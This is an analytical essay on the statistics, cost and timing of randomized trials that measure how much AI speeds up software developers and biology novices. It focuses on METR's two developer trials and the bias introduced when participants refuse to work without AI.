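Showing that the effect of AI changed between METR's first and second trials requires testing the difference between their results. The first trial found a significant slowdown, and neither group in the second showed a significant effect in either direction, but this alone doesn't establish a change. The statistics blog Data Colada calls it a common mistake to infer that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. One estimate may lie just above the significance threshold and the other just below it, with hardly any difference between them.

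The time ratio was 1.19 for all 16 developers in the first trial. In the later trial, it was 0.82 for the returning developers, which is 31% lower (interval 5% to 50%), and 0.96 for the new developers, which is 19% lower (interval 2% to 34%). The intervals come from combining the standard errors. The differences are 2.3 and 2.1 standard errors from zero, slightly larger than chance alone would normally produce.

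This is still weak evidence of a change. Both comparisons use the same first trial, so if chance exaggerated the slowdown in early 2025, it exaggerated both drops. Neither drop meets the stricter standard of about 2.8 standard errors that Kelly and colleagues recommend. The calculation also treats the developers as fixed. Allowing for differences between them, again with a τ of 0.25, reduces the result for the new developers from 2.1 standard errors to about 1.7, which is no longer significant. The returning developers avoid some of this problem, but they are only 10 of the original 16, and AI may already have affected them differently from the other six in the first trial.

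The test also does not measure bias. METR believes that its second trial underestimated the speed-up because of which developers stayed away and which tasks developers withheld. If so, the true change was larger than these figures indicate, but its size would depend on developers and tasks missing from the data, and a larger sample of the same kind would not include them.

### Sample sizes in other studies

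Few other studies of AI and human performance are large enough to detect small effects. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000. The median was 110 participants, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations between two equal groups. Researchers often call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.2 a small one. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better information. Detecting an effect of that size at their strict false-alarm rate requires about 330 to 590 participants.

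Even researchers who calculate in advance how many developers they need may not get that many. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied whether code written with AI is harder for other people to maintain. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new developers were randomly assigned code from the first phase and extended it without AI. The researchers calculated that the second phase needed 128 participants to detect a medium effect with 80% power. Although 449 people signed up, only 151 completed their task, 75 of them in the second phase.

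With 75 people, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.66 standard deviations or more. Its power was 57% for a medium effect and below 20% for a small one. The time measurements were also noisy. Almost half of the 151 participants did not finish in one sitting, so their recorded times included breaks, and the researchers asked them to estimate their time to the nearest half hour instead. The second phase showed no significant difference in completion time or code quality, but Borg and colleagues acknowledge that it could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities. It suggested that any improvement from AI was at most small, and very uncertain.

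In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) compared the security of code written with the free version of Google's Gemini, with the paid version, or without AI. They needed 159 participants, 53 per group, to detect a medium effect. The freelancing platform Upwork invited 2,138 people, and 189 completed the task. The researchers excluded 30 for breaking the rules on AI use, such as using AI in the AI-free group or using the wrong tool, which left exactly the 159 they needed. They found no significant difference in security between the groups, though a difference smaller than the medium effect they had planned for could still exist.

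### Why a non-significant result does not mean no effect

A non-significant result means only that the data do not rule out zero effect. They may not rule out large effects either. For METR's returning developers, the confidence interval runs from a 9% slowdown to a 38% cut in time, which is a 1.6x speed-up. Reporting this result as "AI had no significant effect on speed" would be correct but could suggest that AI made no difference, when it might have been saving these developers more than a third of their time.

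J-PAL warns that people may use inconclusive results from small trials to justify ending a policy that works. In a warning system, the corresponding mistake is to treat an inconclusive trial as reassurance. That mistake is most likely early in an acceleration, when the effect is still small. If the true speed-up is 1.1x, a trial like METR's first will fail to detect it about three times out of four.

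Researchers can still find good evidence that an effect is small, but they have to test for it directly. Kelly and colleagues suggest an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out one that large. For example, they might decide that a speed-up of 1.2x calls for a response, and treat the result as reassuring only if the whole interval lies below 1.2x. If AI had no effect, a trial would need about 360 tasks for an 80% chance of passing this test, the same number as for detecting a 1.2x speed-up.

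By this standard, METR's 47 new developers gave a more informative result than the 10 returning ones, although neither result was statistically significant. The interval for the new developers extends to a 15% cut in time, or a 1.18x speed-up, so it narrowly rules out a 1.2x speed-up on the tasks they submitted, but not on the tasks they held back.

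## What a trial costs and how long it takes

A trial that can detect small changes needs hundreds or thousands of tasks. A government or a large AI company can afford to pay people to do them, and this often costs less than the staff who run the trial. Time is the harder constraint, because AI companies now replace their models faster than researchers can finish a trial.

### Paying the participants

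The developers in METR's first trial completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. At $150 an hour, their pay comes to about $74,000. Becker and colleagues also report that the 143 hours of labelled screen recordings covered 29% of all working time, which implies 493 hours of work and about the same total pay.

METR also paid for time that produced no usable data. Each developer spent less than five hours on calls, surveys and listing tasks, which adds at most $12,000 for all 16. METR paid three other developers in full and then excluded their work, because two were on projects that had paused development and the third had cheated. Rewards for the 88 experts who predicted the result could have added at most about $6,000.

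At two hours per task and $150 an hour, each task costs $300. The table below applies this rate and two others to the sample sizes from the previous section. One is the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial. The other is $500 an hour, an assumed rate for researchers at a leading AI company, which amounts to about $1 million for a full working year.

| What the trial should detect | Tasks | Pay at $50 an hour | At $150 | At $500 |
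|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.4x speed-up | 105 | $10,500 | $31,500 | $105,000 |
| A 1.2x speed-up | 360 | $36,000 | $108,000 | $360,000 |
| A 1.1x speed-up | 1,300 | $130,000 | $390,000 | $1.3 million |
| A rise from 1.2x to 1.4x (two trials) | 2,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $2 million |

The 800 or so tasks in METR's second trial cost about $80,000 if they also took two hours on average. METR therefore got more than three times as many tasks as in the first trial for roughly the same money, but it thinks the lower hourly pay discouraged some developers from taking part.

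Longer tasks raise the cost of a trial in the same proportion as higher hourly pay. Statistical power depends on the number of tasks and how much their times vary, so short tasks give the most evidence per dollar. But much of AI research involves longer tasks. A trial with 360 tasks of 20 hours each, at $500 an hour, would cost $3.6 million in pay alone.

An AI company could run a trial on its own staff for much less, since it already pays them and needs the work done. The main cost would be the extra staff time spent on tasks done without AI. In a trial of 360 tasks that each take two hours without AI, with a true speed-up of 2x, the 180 AI-free tasks would take 180 hours longer than with AI, which would cost $90,000 at $500 an hour.

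### Staff, recruitment and AI fees

METR's researchers searched the 250 most popular projects on GitHub, and others with AI-related labels, for people who had contributed at least five times in the previous three months. They trained each recruit in a half-hour call, held up to four progress calls with most of them, and interviewed everyone at the end for up to an hour. They also checked one in ten of the labelled videos and paid a $250 bonus for accurate work.

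The paper has four authors, who thank 15 other people for help with data collection, technical support and operations. If all this work added up to two people working full-time for a year, at an assumed $200,000 each including overheads, it would have cost $400,000, more than five times what the developers earned for their tasks.

AI usage fees are small by comparison. METR gave 13 developers subscriptions to Cursor. Today's agents process much more text, but prices have fallen. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $20 per million written. Rereading recently processed text costs $0.20 per million tokens. If an agent read a million new tokens, reread 20 million and wrote half a million during a task, the fee would be $18, compared with $300 for the developer.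 Fees would become a large part of the budget only if each developer ran dozens of agents at once.

### The Active Site biology trial

The best-documented budget for a trial of AI assistance comes from biology. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

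Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Participants then worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers consider relatively safe because it cannot replicate by itself.

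The trial controlled access to AI much more strictly than METR's did. Active Site supplied the participants' computers, which blocked AI tools for the internet group and blocked email and messaging for everyone. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later reported any use of AI to help with their studies.

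Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference is not significant, and the 95% interval means that AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's or raised it by a factor of 2.6. There were some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days earlier than the internet group, where 55% did. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success by a factor of about 1.4, but the range again included no effect.

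The main result was imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had assumed success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power. At the rates they observed, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. They suggest larger pilot studies to estimate success rates better, but these would add to the cost and preparation time. A trial that measures completion times has less of this problem, because every finished task adds information.

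### Is money or staff the bottleneck?

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the biology trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $80 for each scheduled hour of participation. METR spent about $150 an hour on pay alone for the developers in its trial. At that rate, pay for the biology trial's roughly 23,900 hours would have been $3.6 million, so a study this long is affordable only with lower-paid participants.

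Righetti compares the $1.9 million with the cost of two biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Although researchers can spread a benchmark's cost by rerunning it on dozens of models, Righetti replies that these benchmarks were mainly useful for showing that models were still worse than experts, and that models overtook the experts on most of them within months. The same thing is happening to measures of programming ability. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models that can do tasks longer than 16 hours.

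Righetti also points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. It is easy to organize, but it makes each comparison less precise if the number of participants stays the same. Splitting the biology trial's 153 participants into three groups instead of two would have increased the standard error of each comparison by about 22%. Keeping the original precision would have required 50% more participants.

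Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people good at running operations. The trial took a four-person team more than a year of dedicated work because they had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Much of this would go faster a second time. AI companies could jointly fund trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Active Site's funders already include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

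Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Trials of AI research would face both problems. Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do, since participants are slow to learn to use it. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. This may not have mattered much, because participants who uploaded more images or used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

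### From the first task to publication

A trial's lag is the time between participants' use of AI and publication of the result. It excludes preparation, because participants use whatever models are available when they start work. A year of preparation therefore delays a first warning by a year, but the data are no older when the result is published.

| Trial | Work began | Publication | Age of first data at publication |
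|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February 2025 | July 2025 | about 5 months |
| METR's second trial | August 2025 | February 24, 2026 | over 6 months |
| Active Site | June 26, 2025 | February 18, 2026 | nearly 8 months |

In METR's first trial, data collection took most of this time. The work came to about 31 hours per developer, less than one full-time week. METR told applicants that the study would last one to two months, but developers chose their own hours and it took about five months. Some exit interviews took place six weeks after the developer's last task.

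Active Site collected its data in eight weeks and published six months after the last session. By then, the average session was almost seven months old.

Both delays could be shorter. After its second trial, METR planned shorter, more intensive experiments. Its recent pilot, which compared two Claude models, needed only eight hours from each participant. METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

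Other kinds of evidence can arrive sooner than a trial. On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic in October. The assessment relied on internal company information, much of which outsiders cannot see. A trial with open data would take longer, but outsiders could check it.

### How quickly models change

A five-month lag was tolerable in early 2025 but is much less so now, as the release dates of Anthropic's Opus models show. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, an average of 53 days apart. If a trial had started the day Opus 4.7 came out and taken as long as METR's first, its result would have been reported about a week before Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5. Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 a few weeks before Opus 5.5, and other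 companies released models too.

Righetti counted four frontier models released during the biology trial. More came out during METR's second trial. Between the end of September 2025 and the trial's report in February, METR added eight models to its list of measured task lengths, and that list does not include every model released.

Many releases bring only small improvements, so their number alone does not show how quickly a result goes out of date. METR (2026) found that the length of tasks that the best models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that other ways of analysing the data changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

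Progress has probably sped up since. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the estimated task length rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very rough, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Task length grows 1.8-fold in six months if it doubles every seven months, and 3.3-fold if it doubles twice as fast. The speed-up in people's work need not grow at the same rate, but a trial's results can easily describe tools that its participants have already stopped using.

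Testing before a model's release leaves even less time. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks in that time. One question it wanted to answer was whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and a productivity trial would ideally help to answer that. Even METR's standard benchmark of task length usually takes at least one to two weeks to run. A trial would fit into 10 business days only if the company let participants use an unreleased model and the participants were already trained, had their tasks ready and could work nearly full-time.

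### How wrong an old result can be

Suppose the true speed-up factor rises steadily from 1.2x to 2x over a year. A trial measures it at the start of the year, and the researchers publish the result six months later. Steady growth means that the factor grows by the same percentage every month, so:

true speed-up at publication = measured speed-up × (2 ÷ 1.2)^(lag in months ÷ 12)

With a lag of six months, a result of 1.2x is published when the true value is already about 1.2 × 1.29 = 1.55x.

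The growth in this example is fast but plausible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported in September that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. These figures describe a company's overall progress, not how fast its staff complete tasks, so they only make growth of this size plausible.

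In the example, the error from the estimate's age is larger than the error from chance. Six months of growth adds 0.26 on the log scale, while the standard error of METR's first trial was 0.079. Growth equals that standard error after just under two months. For a trial of about 1,000 tasks, with a standard error of 0.039, growth equals the standard error after less than one month. Researchers who take several extra months to collect a larger sample get a more precise estimate, but the speed-up has changed since they measured it.

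A government might decide to act once the speed-up reaches 1.5x. The true speed-up would reach that level a little over five months into the year, but with a six-month lag, trial results would not show it until more than 11 months in, when the true speed-up would be about 1.94x. Readers could correct for the lag if they knew how fast the speed-up was growing, but the trials are supposed to find that out.

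Responding to a trial's result also takes time. Righetti argues that AI companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because recent safeguards against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. The same argument applies to AI research. If a company starts planning extra staff reviews or limits on automated work only when a trial measures 1.5x, the planning time adds to the lag.

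### When the model changes during a trial

When a new model comes out during a trial, researchers can keep participants on the old one or let them switch. Keeping the old model makes the result easier to interpret, but participants may resent having to use outdated tools, and the result will be less relevant when it is published.

Active Site let people in the AI group switch models during the trial. They got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The comparison with the internet group was still fair, because both groups worked over the same period. But the result reflects a mixture of models, most of them from before August, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5 in particular. METR's developers could also use any model they liked.

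In principle, researchers could separate the models afterwards by splitting the data by date. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI for each month of their trial, but the intervals for January and May were too wide to fit on the chart. If the 246 tasks had been spread evenly over five months, each month would have had about 50. Each monthly estimate would then have had a standard error of about 0.18, and the trial could have detected a cut in time within a single month only if it was roughly 39% or more.

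Letting developers choose the order of their tasks, as METR did, is riskier when they expect a better model soon. They might save the AI-allowed tasks until its release, so the two conditions would cover different periods. Researchers could prevent this by assigning tasks in small batches, with a deadline for each.

A model can also become unavailable during a trial. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that a US export-control order switched off Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026. A trial of that model would have had to stop or switch to another. Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. Maier points out that a company could alter the quality of a model it hosts without customers being able to tell. Researchers should therefore record the model version and date for every task, and could rerun a few fixed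 test problems each week to detect changes.

### Running trials twice a year

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later, while companies continue to test each new model on benchmarks. The trials would show whether the benchmarks are still a useful guide to people's real work. This is more realistic than running a trial for every release, but the latest result would often be old. The table below shows what the true speed-up would be when the latest published result is 1.2x, assuming a lag of four months and the same growth as in the example above.

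| Trials per year | Truth when the result appears | Truth just before the next result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42x | 2.37x |
| 2 | 1.42x | 1.84x |
| 4 | 1.42x | 1.62x |

Going from one trial a year to two makes a large difference, and going from two to four makes a smaller one. More frequent trials don't shorten the lag, so even a new result is too low.

Each trial must also be large enough to detect a change since the last one. In this example, the speed-up grows by a factor of 1.29 every six months. Detecting that growth with 80% power takes about 370 tasks per trial if results vary as much as in METR's first trial, or 650 if they vary as much as in its second. At $150 an hour, participants would cost $111,000 or $195,000 per trial, before any allowance for differences between developers. A permanent team is a larger commitment, and it is needed because a group that takes a year to prepare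 each trial cannot run two a year.

Righetti's proposal assumes that companies can reverse their decisions to some degree. If a trial shows that a model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them later, as long as it runs the model on its own servers and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. This assumption is weaker for AI research, because a company can restrict its researchers' use of a model but cannot undo the discoveries they have already made with it. Twice-yearly trials are therefore better suited to tracking a gradual acceleration than to preventing a sudden one.

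### Enrolling participants continuously

Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. New participants would keep joining and use new models as they appear. Researchers would not have to start from scratch each time, and could publish a running estimate based on the last few months of data.

They would have to choose how many months to include. A longer window contains more tasks, but they are older on average. Suppose developers complete 80 tasks a month, which costs $288,000 a year at $150 an hour. With the scatter of METR's first trial and the growth in the example above, the errors are:

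| Months of data | Tasks | Error from chance | Error from age | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 15% | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 240 | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| 6 | 480 | 6% | 14% | 15% |

Three months is about the best window here, though a longer one would be better if the speed-up grew more slowly. The figures in the table are for results published immediately, and each month of delay adds about 4% to the error from age.

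A continuous trial measures change less reliably if its participants change. People who join in December may be more skilled with AI than those who joined in March, or more willing to work without it, so the running estimate could move even if the models' effect stayed the same. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping some of the same developers throughout and selecting new ones with a similar mix of experience and projects. They would also need a steady supply of people willing to work without AI.

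### Looking at the data early

Researchers can also test the data before a trial ends and stop if the effect is already clear. Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test can produce a significant result by chance. If AI had no effect and researchers tested at the usual 5% level at four evenly spaced points, they would get a significant result at least once about 12.6% of the time.

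To bring this back to 5%, they need stronger evidence at each look. One standard rule uses the same threshold every time, which for four looks is 2.36 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The trial then needs about 20% more tasks to keep its power, or about 430 instead of 360 for a 1.2x speed-up. Another rule sets the first threshold at about 4 standard errors and lowers it at each later look, to 2.02 at the end. It requires only 2% more tasks, but an early result has to be very strong to pass the threshold.

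This trade-off is worthwhile for a warning system. If the true speed-up were 2x, even the stricter rule would detect it about 90% of the time after a quarter of the tasks, or about three weeks into a trial that collects data for three months. A 1.2x speed-up would be detected at this first look about one time in five under the first rule and less than 1% of the time under the second. Early looks therefore give earlier warning of a large acceleration but hardly help with a small one. A trial that stops early will also tend to overestimate the effect, as small trials do.

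Early analyses of completion times can also mislead, because the slowest tasks are still unfinished. If AI saves time, more of these tasks will be in the AI-free condition, so comparing only finished tasks will understate the benefit of AI. To avoid this, researchers can assign tasks in batches and analyse each batch only once nearly all of it is complete, or use statistical methods that count the hours already spent on unfinished tasks.

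## What happens when developers refuse to work without AI

By February 2026, six months into its second trial, METR no longer trusted the result. The trial used the same basic design as the first, but a growing number of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. The people and tasks missing from the data were probably the ones that AI sped up most.

### METR's second trial

The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new. They had a median of 10 years' experience and worked in 143 code repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150. Over the same months, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers.

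The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. At face value, these are speed-ups of 1.22x and 1.04x. One would expect the new developers to gain more, since AI tends to do better on small, young projects than on the large, old ones in the first trial. The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the opposite result, but the two groups may also have kept different kinds of work out of the trial.

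METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data point to a real acceleration from recent models, but calls the method "now unreliable". METR's report on the trial treats the data as only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown. Based on conversations with participants, METR still thought it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Fifty-seven developers took part when METR repeated its study, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* was wrong to report that METR couldn't repeat it because developers refused to participate. The real difficulty was that the study produced an estimate that looked ordinary but was probably too low, which could mislead readers in a way that having no result would not.

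### Developers who decline and tasks they hold back

Developers who joined the trial had to work without AI on about half of their tasks. Those who expected more from AI had more to lose by joining, so the trial lost the developers with the highest expectations. One participant in the first trial, invited back for the second, felt torn because they wanted to help but liked using AI.

Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the developers who joined. The estimate is too low for developers in general only if those who declined actually gain more from AI, rather than just believing they do. This is plausible, but uncertain because developers badly misjudged AI's effect in the first trial.

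Developers who did join could still leave tasks off the list. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, though the share of tasks held back is unknown. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Bloom had already done something similar in the first trial, so its estimate of AI's effect on productivity may also have been a little too low.

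METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers include the most active users of AI. This gap is a problem for a warning about AI research because researchers at AI companies have early access to the best models and probably work more like the developers who declined than like those who stayed.

### How three missing tasks halve the estimate

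Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take 1.8 hours each and the other four would take half an hour each. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 12.8 hours with it, so the true saving is 36%, a speed-up of about 1.56x.

Now suppose the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI saves the most time. The remaining seven would take 14 hours without AI and 11.3 with it. Even with perfect measurement and no bad luck in the random assignment, the trial would show a saving of 19%, or a 1.24x speedup. That figure is accurate for the seven tasks, but they don't represent the developer's normal work.

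More data would not help. If everyone withheld tasks in this way, a trial ten times as large would have ten times as many of the wrong tasks. With the scatter of METR's first trial, the intervals around the 19% would be roughly as follows:

| Tasks in the trial | 95% interval for the change in time | Includes the true saving of 36%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% less to 3% more | barely |
| 250 | 31% less to 6% less | no |
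| 4,000 | 22% less to 16% less | no |

Only the smallest trial has an interval that contains the true value, and only because that interval is so wide. The largest trial would look the most convincing, but its whole interval would be far from the true value.

### Setting bounds on the missing work

Researchers can't calculate the bias from the tasks they have, but they can work out how large it could be. Let R be the time ratio on the submitted tasks, W the unknown ratio on the withheld ones, and m the withheld share of all the work, measured in the hours it would take without AI. Then:

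true time ratio = (1 − m) × R + m × W

In the example, R is 0.81 and m is 0.3. A task can't take negative time, so W is at least zero and the true ratio is at least 0.56. It is reasonable to assume that AI helps at least as much on the withheld tasks as on the others, because that is why developers withheld them. The true ratio is then at most 0.81, and the saving is between 19% and 44%, a range that contains the true 36%.

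The same formula gives a sense of what the new developers' 4% could be hiding. The table shows the true speed-up factor for different guesses about the missing work:

| Share of work withheld | AI halves the time on it | AI cuts the time to a quarter | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09x | 1.12x | 1.16x |
| 25% | 1.18x | 1.28x | 1.39x |
| 50% | 1.37x | 1.65x | 2.08x |

These figures don't account for random variation, which widens the range further, and they cover only tasks that participating developers withheld. If a modest share of work is missing, the true speed-up is still well below 2x, which supports METR's view that the bias has limits.

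How much withheld tasks distort a trial's result depends a good deal on their length, because a small share of tasks can be a large share of the work. Suppose a developer submits nine 2-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, but withholds a tenth task because they refuse to do it without AI. That task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, so it accounts for more than half of the hours the full list would take without AI. The trial would measure a 1.04x speedup, when the true speedup for the full list is almost 2x. An average that counts every task equally, which is closer to METR's own method, would give about 1.3x for the full list.

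Bounds like these would be much tighter if researchers knew m. They could ask developers to list every task they do during the trial, including those they won't submit, and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Developers will do most of the withheld tasks anyway, using AI, so researchers could also record how long those tasks actually take with AI and rely on forecasts only for the time without it.

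### Unfinished tasks, overlapping hours and different work

METR considered the trial's other problems less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their AI-free tasks. If developers give up on the longest AI-free tasks, AI looks less useful than it is. Suppose five tasks would take 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours without AI, an average of 2.4, and AI would halve that average to 1.2. If the developer abandons the 5-hour task, the AI-free average falls to 1.75 hours, and the ratio of time with AI to time without it rises from 0.50 to 0.69. Unfinished tasks are easier to deal with than withheld ones, because the researchers know which tasks are unfinished and have a forecast for each.

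Agents also make it hard to say how long a task took. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something unrelated for the hour it runs, and then spend 15 minutes checking the result. That is 85 minutes from start to finish but only 25 minutes of the developer's attention. If the task takes 75 minutes by hand, AI either makes it take 13% longer or triples the developer's speed, depending on which number they report. Counting the waiting time understates the benefit when the developer uses it for other work, while leaving it out overstates the benefit when they don't. Bloom admitted to browsing social media while prompts ran, often for much longer than the prompts took, although less so during the trial.

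Becker and colleagues consider the time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once, and the problem will grow as more people work this way. One reader of Bloom's post was already rotating between three agents on three tasks in the summer of 2025.

Some developers also told METR that they chose different work when they had agents, favouring tasks that suit AI. Leaving such tasks out of the trial could make the estimate too low, because it would miss some of the largest time savings, while including them could make it too high, because it may count savings on work that hardly matters. METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but without AI the researcher might sensibly not have built it at all.

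Differences in quality cause a similar problem, because some developers wrote different amounts of tests and documentation depending on whether they had AI. A trial will show no speed-up for a developer who uses the time AI saves to write better tests, and will overstate the speed-up for one who lets an agent produce sloppier code.

### What the remaining data can tell us

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger who goes by TFD (2026) searched METR's published data for signs of the gains that might be missing. TFD found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected, before the coin flip, to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest.

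TFD compared developers using a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate effect for each person but pulls it towards the group average, so that a few lucky tasks don't make someone look exceptional. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the developer who gained most saved 25%.

TFD also makes a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that half of all tasks and half of all developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble those with large expected gains, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained most. Under these assumptions, AI saves about 20% of the time, a 1.25x speed-up. TFD uses assumptions intended to favour a large speed-up and does not present the figure as a best guess.

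This is useful evidence against very large hidden gains. Even on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, the measured saving was only 12%, so perhaps AI would also have saved less time than they expected on the tasks they withheld. However, TFD gives no confidence intervals and picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The adjustment also relies on the tasks left in the trial. If developers withheld nearly every task on which AI cuts the time needed by 90%, even the best remaining tasks provide little evidence about the withheld ones.

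### When the control group uses AI anyway

Contamination is the opposite problem to refusal: people agree to work without AI and then use it. It too makes AI look less useful.

A larger trial outside software gives an idea of how often people in a control group use AI anyway. In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues had 1,174 adults in Argentina solve a business problem online, some of them with an AI assistant (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Participants were not allowed to leave the web page, but 31% of the control group did. The researchers saved each person's answer every minute and searched these snapshots for traces of AI, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation. They found traces for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had left the page and then added a suspiciously large block of text at once, so about 13% had probably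 used AI.

In the group with the assistant, 84% used it. Random assignment therefore raised the share of people using AI by only about 71 percentage points, so the measured benefit of access to AI is smaller than the benefit of using it. If access affects productivity only through use, dividing the measured benefit by 0.71 gives an estimate of the benefit of use. Cruces and colleagues mention this option but focus on access, and describe their estimates as conservative.

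At this rate, contamination lowers the reported saving much less than withholding does. In the ten-task example, if developers secretly used AI on a random 13% of their AI-free tasks, the reported saving would fall from 36% to about 33%. If that 13% were the tasks where AI helps most, it would fall to about 29%. Withholding three tasks lowered it to 19%.

People can also break the rules by accident. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), a ten-person study, one person in the AI-free group twice opened an AI summary in a web search. The researchers kept this person's data because the summaries were a brief and apparently useless distraction. Such cases will become more common as companies build AI into ordinary software, and they make it harder to define "without AI". An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that the control group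 always has some technology, and that people stop calling some tools AI once they are used to them.

As remedies, the experts suggested monitoring the control group, blocking AI sites, lending out restricted laptops, or keeping the two groups apart. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay, so that researchers could exclude the affected data. Several thought it important to give people a reason to comply as well as policing them. Strict controls are easiest in a short laboratory study. They would be hard to impose on developers who work for months on their own computers, and would probably lead more of them to decline to take part.

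### Did the pay cut cause the refusals?

METR cut hourly pay by two-thirds just as AI tools were improving quickly, so the trial can't show which change made people less willing to take part. From interviews and surveys, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI were the main reason and that lower pay probably contributed.

A simple calculation suggests that the two causes reinforce each other. Suppose a developer plans to do ten tasks, trial or no trial, that take an hour each with AI. If AI doubles their speed, the five AI-free tasks take two hours each, and joining the trial adds 5 hours of work. At $50 an hour, METR pays for all 15 hours, a total of $750. That is $150 for each extra hour. A developer who expects a larger speed-up gets a worse deal:

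| Speed-up the developer expects | Pay per extra hour, at $50 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | $550 | $1,650 |
| 2x | $150 | $450 |
| 4x | $83 | $250 |
| 10x | $61 | $183 |

A developer who values an hour of free time at $100 would accept the old rate however much they expected AI to speed them up. At the new rate, they would decline if they expected a speed-up of more than 3x, which is about what the median respondent reported in METR's 2026 survey. By this reasoning, the pay cut could have kept many developers out of the trial, mainly those who expected the largest speed-ups.
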